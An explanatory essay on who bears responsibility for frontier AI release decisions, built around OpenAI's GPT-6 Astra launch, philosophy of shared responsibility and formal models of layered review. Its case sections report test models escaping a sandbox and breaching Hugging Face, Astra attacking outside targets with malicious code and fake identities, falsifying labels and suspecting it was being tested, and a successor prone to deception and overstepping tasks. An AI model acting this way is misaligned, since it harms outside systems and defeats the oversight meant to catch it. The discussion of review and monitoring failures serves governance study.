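# Who is responsible for AI deployment decisions when oversight can fail

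## The decision to release an AI system and the checks around it

A deployment decision is a decision to release an AI system, widen access to it, or use it inside the company that built it. A few companies, known as frontier developers, make these decisions for the most capable general-purpose models. A release is hard to undo. For example, if someone has used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, withdrawing the model does not fix the flaw.

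Several bodies usually check a company's decision to release an AI system. Some of these oversight institutions are inside the company, such as a safety group or a board committee, and others are outside it, such as an auditor or a regulator. Any of them can miss a fault, and each has a reason to check less carefully because the others are also checking. This leaves two questions that people often confuse: who had to get the decision right, and who has to answer for it if it was wrong.

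### One release from start to finish

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and Astra went through different checks at each stage.

The engineers who build and test a model see it first and know it best. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, alongside its actions, but they tend to find only what they have thought to look for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules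 after the Hugging Face breach*). For Astra, according to the safety document released at launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added behavioural tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, an initial period of restricted use, and monitoring that pages a person who can halt the work. People at this level can therefore stop a test or a training run, but they do not decide whether to launch the model.

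Their results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, the group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It then reads a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and recommends release, further tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. The group knows what the two reports contain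 and can ask for more, but its role is advisory.

Outsiders cannot be sure how OpenAI organises its assessment of catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the system and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI writes that, for Astra, the Safeguards Report informed both the group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the protections were sufficient for a public launch. The executive has the broadest power in the chain but probably knows the model mostly secondhand, through such reports.

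The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executive and, according to OpenAI (2025), oversees major model releases. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Its members rely on what the leadership sends them and what they think to ask for.

Outside evaluators can examine a model only as far as the developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the setting might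 be fake, so the institute left open how far the result applies to real systems. A private evaluator, Apollo Research, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published both sets of findings, but its leadership still had the authority to decide how to respond.

OpenAI also released the system in steps. Axios reported that a limited set of organisations had access first, that paying customers would follow within days, and that OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Each step is a separate deployment decision and a chance to stop the release.

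On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The case is good evidence that an internal check can stop a launch, but it doesn't show how often such checks let through a model they should have stopped.

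### Five ways in which oversight fails

An oversight institution can lack information, expertise, independence, power or time, and curing one of these does little for the others.

A checker lacks information when it never receives facts that would change its judgement. Apollo, for instance, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare how often Astra remarked on being tested with the rate for an older model. A checker lacks expertise when it has the facts but cannot interpret them. Monash Lens' *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate* warns that social media platforms may underinvest in local languages and culture, which leaves moderation systems struggling with slang and mixed speech. A checker lacks independence when it depends on the people it checks. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory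 Group. A checker lacks power when a launch can go ahead despite its objections. The same leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A checker can also lack time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and it cited the short window and the model's frequent remarks about being tested as reasons to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence.

Missing information is probably the most awkward of these problems because it can undermine several checks at once. The advisory group, the executive and the board all rely heavily on reports that start with the company's own tests. If those tests miss a dangerous behaviour, all three can fail for the same reason, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. Anyone who counts them as three independent protections will overestimate the safety of the launch.

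### What "responsible" can mean

*Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* retells a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to illustrate the different senses of "responsibility". The captain had role responsibility because his post gave him the duty to keep the ship safe. He had causal responsibility if his drinking caused the wreck. A storm can also be causally responsible, since this sense implies no blame. Moral responsibility means that a person deserves blame or praise, which normally requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. Legal responsibility means that a court can punish someone or make them pay, and the law sometimes does this to parties who did nothing wrong, such as an employer whose employee made the mistake.

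Suppose that a newly released model helps someone break into a hospital's network. An engineer who misread a test result may have helped cause the release but deserve little blame for it. The executive who never saw the result still had the job of making sure somebody checked it. The company may have to pay for the harm regardless of what either of them knew. People who disagree about whether the engineer or the executive "was responsible" may both be right, because they may be using different concepts of responsibility. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent distinguishes six such concepts and uses the relations between them to identify the sources of these disputes.

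Responsibility can also be forward-looking, meaning a duty to make sure something goes right, or backward-looking, meaning being rightly blamed, punished or made to pay after something has gone wrong. Role responsibility is mostly forward-looking, while blame and liability are backward-looking. The same person often bears both kinds, but not always. For example, a safety manager can neglect every duty and never face a claim for damages because, by luck, no accident followed, and a company can owe damages for a defect that nobody in it could have found.

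Accountability is narrower than responsibility. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because without them the actor merely provides information, but he requires only that consequences be possible. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and they include a veto of the actor's decision. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's findings.

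On this definition, OpenAI's board is a forum for its chief executive, since it can demand reports and reverse decisions. Publishing a system card does not amount to accountability, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum, as Bovens argues about transparency in general. The UK institute falls somewhere between the two, since it questions and judges but relies on others to impose consequences. Bovens also regards accountability as retrospective, while allowing that it serves prevention too. For releases that could do severe harm, most of its value would have to come from what people do beforehand because they expect to have to explain themselves.

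### Five rival answers

One common view is that the developer is responsible first, whatever anyone else did or failed to do. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the main reason for this view, which is that developers have privileged knowledge of their models and may be best placed to manage certain risks. It also gives the main objection, which is that some risks appear only in use, and the businesses that deploy a model can modify it or use it in ways its developer never intended.

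Others argue that a named person, the executive who signs the release, should answer for it, because that person could have refused to sign and had control of the staff and money needed to make the system safe. However, an executive may sign in good faith without knowing about a serious problem because a report left it out.

On a more demanding view, every contributor is fully responsible. An engineer who knew of a serious fault and stayed silent is not excused, on this view, because many colleagues did too. The view is a response to the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome when many people each contributed a little to it.

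Jackson thinks that OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not make such a choice. If a public regulator made it instead, it would be natural to hold the regulator responsible for any release it allowed. The risk is that developers would treat permission as the end of their own duty, and the regulator would be judging a model it knew less well than they did.

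The remaining answer divides responsibility into shares. Many commenters to NTIA wanted accountability to follow a system through its whole life, with each party answering according to its role. Monash Lens describes how this goes wrong when builders, deployers and regulators each hold a part but no one clearly owns the system, leaving harms that none of them answers for. Each share also shrinks as more people are involved. If twenty people hold equal shares, each has a twentieth, and adding twenty more cuts that to a fortieth. Adding people would not reduce anyone's responsibility if every contributor answered in full.

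These answers can be combined. A legislature could give the developer the duty to prevent harm, require an executive to sign off on the release, and leave courts to divide any damages. The remaining dispute is whether a check elsewhere reduces anyone's own duty to get the decision right.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can show that one of these answers is unfair or contradicts itself, but not that a rule based on a better answer would make releases safer. Formal models work out what follows from stated assumptions, for example that two reviewers make their mistakes independently, and are of little use for understanding a company where that assumption is false. Experiments and field trials can test whether people check more carefully when they expect to explain themselves, but cannot prove that anyone has a duty to check.

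Accident inquiries can often obtain documents and testimony that researchers never see, so they are good at explaining why a particular flight or launch went ahead. But because they start from disasters, they cannot easily determine how often the same failing did no harm. Case reports on AI releases have the same weakness, and much of their information comes from the companies themselves, as does most of the account of Astra.

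Written rules from other dangerous industries, AI companies or legislatures establish who formally holds a duty, but not whether people follow the rules or whether the duty is assigned to the right people. Surveys show what experts believe. Employees' testimony can reveal facts that no published document contains, though a witness sees only part of a company and may have a grievance or a stake in it. A case for placing responsibility on someone therefore needs at least an argument that the duty is fair to impose and evidence that imposing it changes what people do.

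## What philosophers say about responsibility shared among many people

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, but a company that releases an AI model has the same problem. One team chooses the tests, another runs them, someone else writes the report and an executive signs.

### Blaming the top or blaming everyone

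Blaming whoever stands highest in the chain of authority is the simplest response, but a chief executive has only loose control over what thousands of employees do, and may have had no way to prevent a particular mistake. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a "familiar ritual" in which a leader takes responsibility and, at least in politics, suffers few consequences. After that, people often stop looking for anyone else at fault.

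Others prefer to blame the organisation. A company can pay compensation and change its procedures in ways that no employee can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about whether a group can have intentions or deserve moral blame, but Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks this disagreement matters little in practice. A court can fine a company, and the fine will affect the people in it, whether or not the company is a moral agent. Thompson objects only to blaming the organisation alone, because then every member is equally to blame or every member is excused. An engineer who protested against a release would be blamed or excused along with a colleague who hid a bad test result.

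Thompson thinks the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 made a related mistake. It chose not to judge individuals and blamed much of the disaster on a "failure of imagination". Because its report doesn't identify who failed to share information, readers cannot tell which jobs to redesign.

Thompson instead asks about each person separately. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Normally an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In organisations this test excuses too many people, because anyone can say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one employee, it also excuses any replacement, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other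 sufficient act been present. If two managers approve a launch and either approval would have been enough, neither was strictly necessary. But each would have been necessary without the other, so both managers helped cause the launch.

Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Perhaps no single person caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but investigators can often find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

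Thompson is strict about ignorance as an excuse. In his view, ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that a drilling team was likely to make a certain kind of mistake, for example because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly. The executive need not have foreseen that a specific team would ignore a specific procedure. Thompson is almost as strict about compulsion. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Their limited options affect what we can blame them for, but they are still responsible.

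Advisers can offer the excuse that somebody else made the decision. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson thinks this excuse sometimes works, depending on how much influence the adviser had. On this view, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could share responsibility for a release that it recommended but had no power to order.

Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can, the harm may exceed anything the individuals did wrong. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to declare such shortfalls, mainly because of the methods they use. Thompson's remedy is that after a failure, someone should name particular people to watch over how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If it fails again, everyone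 will know who had that job.

Thompson admits that the remedy has drawbacks. It involves even more people, and the overseers must be both independent and well informed. These requirements conflict, because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people under scrutiny. OpenAI's advisory group probably knows far more about Astra than Apollo Research could learn in its short visit, but Apollo was more independent.

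### Four barriers in computing

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that society's growing reliance on computers was eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits that argument in light of machine learning. It restates the four barriers to accountability she described and explains what each one hides.

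When many people have a hand in a harm, it is hard to see who caused it. Developers can present errors as "bugs", an unavoidable part of software, which makes it hard to see whether anyone was at fault. People also blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, which draws attention away from the humans who should answer for the harm. Finally, software companies keep their rights in a product while disclaiming responsibility for it in terms of service that users click through. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, uses these four barriers to accountability to examine the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

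Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises these barriers further. For example, a developer who says that all large models make things up is using a newer version of the bug excuse. Saying that a model escaped from its sandbox, though accurate, leaves out whoever decided that the model did not need monitoring.

Some of these barriers cause honest confusion about who was at fault, while others help people avoid blame they know they deserve. Better records would help with the confusion. They would help much less with ownership without liability, because everyone can already see who owns the product and the contract exempts the owner from paying.

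Cooper and colleagues also distinguish being at fault for a harm from having to answer for it. Someone at fault is almost always answerable, but people who are not at fault can be answerable too. A company may have to send an executive to explain a failure the executive did not cause, because of the executive's position or ability to explain it.

### "Someone competent will check it"

One excuse matters more for deployment decisions than any of these, because it sounds reasonable and is often partly true. An engineer might put it as follows:

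1. A competent body will review my work before the release.
2. If my work contains a serious fault, the reviewers will find it and stop the release.
3. So the release will be safe whether or not I catch the fault myself.
4. I have a duty to secure an outcome only if the outcome depends on what I do.
5. So the safety of this release is not mine to secure.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1, 2 or 4.

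Step 2 is nearly true if the reviewers have the test logs, enough time and the power to stop the launch, and miss only one serious fault in a hundred. But even then, the engineer's care makes a difference. If careful engineers send the reviewers one faulty model in fifty, one model in 5,000 will go out with a serious fault. If careless engineers send them one faulty model in five, one in 500 will, even if the reviewers work just as well.

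If the reviewers were perfect, this reply would fail and the dispute would move to step 4. But the reviewers could make the same argument about the engineers, who are also competent, and they can stay perfect only as long as they don't accept it. If the argument excuses everyone who could have caught a fault, then nobody had to catch it, which is Thompson's objection to "someone else would have". Goodin (2018), in *Constitutive Responsibility*, gives another reason to doubt step 4. People whose own contribution makes almost no causal difference can still be responsible for being part of a larger whole that does make a difference.

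A good check still changes what the engineer has to do. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), distinguishes a duty to perform a particular action from a responsibility to see to it that something happens. A person responsible for seeing that the dog is fed need not feed it themselves, but they do have to satisfy themselves that some arrangement will get it fed, check from time to time that the arrangement still works, and change it if it doesn't. An owner who never checked has been irresponsible even if the dog happened to find food in a neighbour's rubbish.

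By this standard, an engineer with excellent reviewers does not have to repeat their tests, but must make sure that the reviewers are actually examining the relevant part of the system, that they receive the bad results along with the good, and that the arrangement has not changed unnoticed since the last release.

Now suppose the engineer has reason to think the check will fail. The reviewers have had three days, they have not seen the logs that worried the engineer's team, and they report to the executive who wants the launch. The engineer knows that Step 2 is false, so can no longer plead ignorance. On Goodin's view, the engineer has to repair the arrangement or find a substitute. That could mean sending the reviewers the logs, asking for more time or refusing to certify the work.

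The engineer might reply that the reviewers would have approved the model whatever anyone told them. A family doctor tried a similar defence in the 2011 English case *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group*. The doctor had negligently delayed referring a patient to hospital, and argued that the hospital would have treated the patient negligently even if the referral had arrived on time. The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes Lord Neuberger's answer that much depends on the facts, but in many such cases both parties can be responsible for the damage.

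Most contributors are between these cases. They believe somebody is checking but have not found out how well. In Goodin's example, a security guard fails to search a corridor where terrorists have hidden a bomb. The guard has a better excuse if he justifiably thought somebody else was searching it than if he justifiably thought a large bomb was unlikely to be there. So relying on another person's check can reduce blame, but only if the belief is justified. An engineer who knows that the whole company is racing to meet a launch date has less reason to assume the review was thorough.

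### Duties that overlap

Goodin thinks people are often wrong to imagine responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that the engineer must have less if the reviewers take some. This assumption is part of what makes the engineer's argument tempting. Suppose a swimmer drowns at the same distance from two lifeguards, and neither goes in, although either easily could have. Goodin thinks each is fully to blame, not half to blame, because either could have prevented the death alone. The same is true of an engineer and a reviewer who both saw the same alarming result, if either could have stopped the release by reporting it.

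Goodin's example of passing the buck is closer to the relationship between a developer and a regulator. A firm uses a process that it knows will cause harm in the long run. It takes its profits and declares bankruptcy, confident that the government will clean up, but the government does not. Goodin holds the government at least partly responsible for the harm and the firm still fully responsible.

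Suppose ten yachtsmen are each fully responsible for the same $100 of damage to a jetty. If each paid in full, the owner would collect $1,000, so Goodin concludes that full responsibility sets only an upper limit on what any of them should pay. One yachtsman could pay the whole $100, or each could pay $10, and anyone who pays nothing is still responsible for the damage. Assigning each of twenty people a twentieth of the responsibility for an AI release may be a sensible way to split the damages, but it is a poor account of what each of them should have done.

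Overlapping duties need not be equal. In *Apportioning responsibilities*, Goodin (1987) argues that people bear different responsibilities mainly because they have different tasks. Some people have backup tasks, like godparents who must step in if the parents fail. In his example, a child dies of neglect. The mother is most to blame. Although the neighbours had a better view of what was happening, a public health visitor who should have called at the house is more to blame than they are, because detecting neglect was the visitor's job.

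Goodin accepts that people deserve less blame when their tasks were unclear. This is a weakness in his account when it is applied to companies, because a company that never settles who is supposed to check a model's training data could reduce the blame on everyone who failed to check it. Thompson would answer by looking at the people who could have assigned the task and did not.

### Taking up the slack

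Philosophers disagree about how much of a neglected duty a person's colleagues must take on. They call this the problem of taking up the slack and usually discuss it with examples of aid. Suppose ten countries ought each to take in a tenth of a group of refugees, and three refuse. David Miller, in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), holds that the other seven have done what justice requires once they take in their fair share, and that responsibility for the remaining refugees stays with the three. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), and Zofia Stemplowska, in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016), argue that duty can require more than a fair share.

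Both positions have some merit. If the seven countries always cover for the three, countries lose little by refusing, and more may try it. But the unfairness is between the countries, and if the seven do only their share, the refugees suffer for it.

The comparison with aid is imperfect because an engineer who helps to build a dangerous model is contributing to the harm, and is not just a bystander who could help. A duty not to harm people does not seem to be limited to a fair share, so someone could agree with Miller about refugees and still think that the engineer has to act when the reviewers fail.

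Miller's limit is more persuasive when applied to extra work than to sharing information. Passing on a worrying log takes an engineer a few minutes, and it is hard to see how fairness could excuse withholding it. Redoing the reviewers' job every evening because the company will not hire enough of them is a much larger demand. It may also make things worse, since managers who know engineers will cover for the review have less reason to fix it. An engineer who covers for a weak check should therefore also report that it is weak.

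### The engineer's duty and the power to act on it

Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering, thinks engineers have a duty that managers do not. *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) starts from the evening before the Challenger launch, when a senior manager told an engineer-turned-manager to think like a manager. Managers may weigh safety against cost and schedule. An engineer belongs to a profession whose code puts public safety first, and on Davis's account cannot set that code aside because an employer wants a different answer.

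Davis regards the code of ethics as a convention among engineers. Each engineer benefits when the others follow it, because an employer who wants to cut corners cannot simply get another engineer to do it. Each therefore owes it to the others to follow the code too. If the convention holds, the excuse "someone else would have done it" is false, because the next engineer would also have refused.

The main objection is that employees lack the power to act on such a duty. A company can overrule an engineer, move them to another project or dismiss them. Thompson's view of compulsion partly answers this objection, because it holds a person with few options responsible only for what they did with those options. According to a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson judges low-level officials by what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances. On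 this view, an engineer who could not have stopped a launch may be to blame for not reporting a fault, but not for the launch.

The objection still partly applies to AI. The convention protects engineers only if enough of them follow it, and the people who train AI models come from many fields and generally need no professional licence. If a colleague is ready to sign instead, an engineer who refuses may lose their job and change nothing. This is a reason to give engineers stop authority, the power to halt a release without the consent of those who want it to proceed. It is also a reason to put more of the blame on executives who withhold that power.

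### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

All of this assumes that a person could have known enough to prevent the harm. Andreas Matthias questioned that assumption in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to blame manufacturers or operators for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it, and that a machine that learns can come to behave in ways neither of them could have predicted. He concluded that nobody deserves the blame for some of what such a machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the broader point that people now share so many tasks with machines that it can be hard to trace a victim's harm directly to any one person.

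The best reply is that developers can predict that their models will sometimes do unpredictable things. Thompson's executive did not have to foresee the exact mistake, only mistakes of that kind. A company that releases a learning system knowing it may misbehave in unforeseen ways has chosen to take that risk, and can be held responsible for it. But a developer might test thoroughly, release cautiously and still run into a behaviour that no competent tester would have looked for. In that case there may be nobody to blame, though the developer still had a duty to test and monitor the model, and a court may still be able to make the developer pay.

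The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator often takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash is a common example. In an AI company, the operator could be the employee who is paged at night when a model under test misbehaves.

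Defenders of blaming the operator can reply that operators sometimes fail at jobs they were able to do. An employee who had a clear warning and the power to halt the test, but ignored the warning for an hour, is not a scapegoat. Thompson's criteria help separate this case from the ones that worry Elish, because they concern what the employee knew and could have done. And if Goodin is right, blaming the employee does not reduce anyone else's blame. The manager who let the false alarms continue would also be at fault if the pager had gone off thirty-nine times that night before the real warning.

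## What formal models say about adding more checkers

When a check sometimes fails, an obvious response is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail on the same releases, and on whether people check less carefully when they know others are checking too.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose three bodies review every release, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one body makes a miss by the others no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same dangerous release is

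0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases all three miss for a shared reason, perhaps because the company's own tests never triggered the dangerous behaviour. Each body still misses 10% overall. The shared cases supply 2 percentage points of that, so the other 8 must come from the remaining 98% of cases, in which each body misses with probability 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%. If the misses in those cases are independent, the chance that all three miss is

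0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082^3 ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%.

That is about twenty times the first figure, although each reviewer is as good as before. A company that tested its reviewers one at a time would see no difference between the two situations. Hiring a fourth reviewer of the same quality would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 2%.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025), NASA engineer Harry Jones writes that no amount of redundancy can reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, compared with a fifth in the example above. With a tenth, the three reviewers would all miss about 1.07% of dangerous releases, still more than ten times the figure for independent checks. Jones is writing about engineered systems, but reviewers who all read the same company's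 reports may well have more of their failures in common.

The same arithmetic applies to the techniques developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compare seven real techniques and judge that the three easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. They base this judgment on argument, not on tests of models, and call the analysis exploratory.

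Correlation is easier to measure when the checkers are themselves AI models, which developers now often use to check other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If they had erred independently, this would have happened less than once. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

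k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The three reviewers in the earlier example have a correlation of only about 0.18, and that was enough to multiply their joint misses by twenty.

Kohli's questions were often ambiguous, and the models are no longer the best available, so the exact number may not apply to safety reviews. Better models may not solve the problem, though. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

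Independence is also not worth having at any price. For two checkers who miss a share p1 and p2 of the dangerous cases, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both miss as

p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous releases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss 4.2% of those releases. If the company replaces one of them with an outsider who has had three days with the model and misses 30%, the share that both miss rises to 4.4%, even though the correlation falls to 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when pairs of models judged true and false claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but had little consistent effect on how often both accepted a false claim.

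A panel that shares a blind spot also looks more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, while the random variation in their average score falls by about 70%, so the score becomes more consistent but stays almost as biased. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that the scores of a panel of AI judges, and the disagreements between them, cannot reveal an error all the judges share without an outside standard to compare them with. A company could create such a standard by planting known faults in a test model and counting how many its reviewers find.

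None of this depends on anyone's motives, because honest and careful reviewers can share a blind spot too.

### Who raises the alarm

Motives matter when a check depends on somebody choosing to speak. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one person's sacrifice is enough to protect everyone. For example, N engineers might all notice the same serious fault. Any engineer who raises the alarm loses c, perhaps in goodwill from a manager. If nobody raises it, each of them loses v, which is larger than c.

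An engineer who expects everyone else to stay silent should speak, and one who expects a colleague to speak should stay silent. If the engineers are all alike and can't agree on who will do it, the natural solution is one in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. For anyone to be willing to leave the choice to chance, speaking and silence must be equally costly. Speaking always costs c. Silence costs v, but only if the other N − 1 engineers are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So

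c = v × q^(N−1), which gives q = (c/v)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, or

(c/v)^(N/(N−1)).

If c/v = 0.1, an engineer who is alone always speaks, because c is less than v. With two engineers, each stays silent 10% of the time, and both stay silent 1% of the time. With five, all stay silent 5.6% of the time, and with ten, 7.7%. The figure approaches 10% as the group grows. Each added engineer makes the others more likely to stay silent, which outweighs the benefit of having one more person who might speak.

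What an engineer loses by speaking up (c) matters even more than the number of witnesses. The model compares it with v, what the engineer personally loses from a bad release. With ten engineers, the chance that all stay silent is 46% if the company punishes people who object and c/v rises to 0.5, but 0.6% if it protects them and c/v falls to 0.01. An engineer may lose very little from a bad release even when the public loses a great deal, and if v is smaller than c, nobody speaks up.

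The model assumes that every engineer has seen the fault and knows that the others have too. It also assumes that they face the same costs, care only about their own losses and decide without talking to each other, and that a single alarm is enough to stop the release. Real companies break most of these assumptions, and even laboratory games that reproduce them fit the model only partly. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the prediction that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that the whole group is more likely to fail. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), however, tested groups of three to about 100 people and found that individual volunteering did not fall steadily with group size. The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that a tenth witness makes an alarm less likely, though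 it suggests that ten witnesses are worth much less than ten times one.

If the company names one engineer as the person who must speak, that engineer can no longer count on anyone else to do it, and will speak as long as c is less than v, even without a threat of punishment. The others can then stay silent without harm. If c is not less than v, the company has to penalise silence or make speaking easier, for example by giving the engineer the authority to stop a deployment.

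But this works only if the named engineer learns of the fault. If they hear of only 90% of serious faults, no one raises the alarm for the other 10%, which is worse than the 7.7% failure rate when ten engineers have all seen the problem and none is named. So when one engineer is named, everyone else must have a duty to tell that person what they know.

Engineers who care about the public will count the public's losses as part of v, which makes c/v tiny and deliberate silence very rare. They can still fail to report a fault if each mistakenly believes that a colleague already has. Having a named person helps with this too, because everyone knows whom to ask.

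### Effort that nobody can see

It's often hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer studied the test results or skimmed them. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, each team member chooses how hard to work, and others can see only what the team produces.

Suppose an extra day of checking by any of five reviewers would save the company $1,000 in expected losses, and the reviewer would need at least $400 to do it. The day's work is worth doing, but if the five split the saving equally, a reviewer would get only $200 for the day and wouldn't do it. Giving each reviewer $400 would cost the company $2,000 for every $1,000 saved. Holmström showed that no way of dividing exactly what a team produces can make it in everyone's interest to put in the right amount of effort.

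His solution is for someone outside the team to break the link between what the team produces and what its members receive. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes this person as an external "budget breaker" who uses group rewards and punishments. The outsider might pay every reviewer a large bonus if the team meets its target and nothing if it falls short. A reviewer who slacks then risks losing the whole bonus rather than a fifth of it.

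Holmström's solution is hard to apply to AI releases. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that it does not generally work when people dislike risk. Few employees would accept a contract under which a colleague's mistake could cost them a year's pay. Disasters are also rare, so after a year without one it is hard to tell whether the reviewers were careful or lucky. The budget breaker also stands to gain if the team fails, since it then keeps the money.

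Holmström's result shows that people who are each fully responsible for a harm have less financial reason to prevent it when they share the cost of compensation. If Goodin's ten yachtsmen expect to split the cost of the jetty equally, each has only a tenth of the financial incentive to steer carefully, and the rest of the incentive has to come from something other than compensation.

A more practical approach is to make individual effort visible. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that even a noisy ranking of who worked hardest can restore good incentives in a version of Holmström's problem. A company could log which reviewer examined which results, or compare reviewers using planted faults. Small teams also help. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that they can write more efficient incentive contracts than large teams when the employer sees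 only joint output.

Holmström's model depends on self-interest more than any of the others. A reviewer who cares as much about the company's $1,000 as about their own $400 will do the extra day's work without a bonus.

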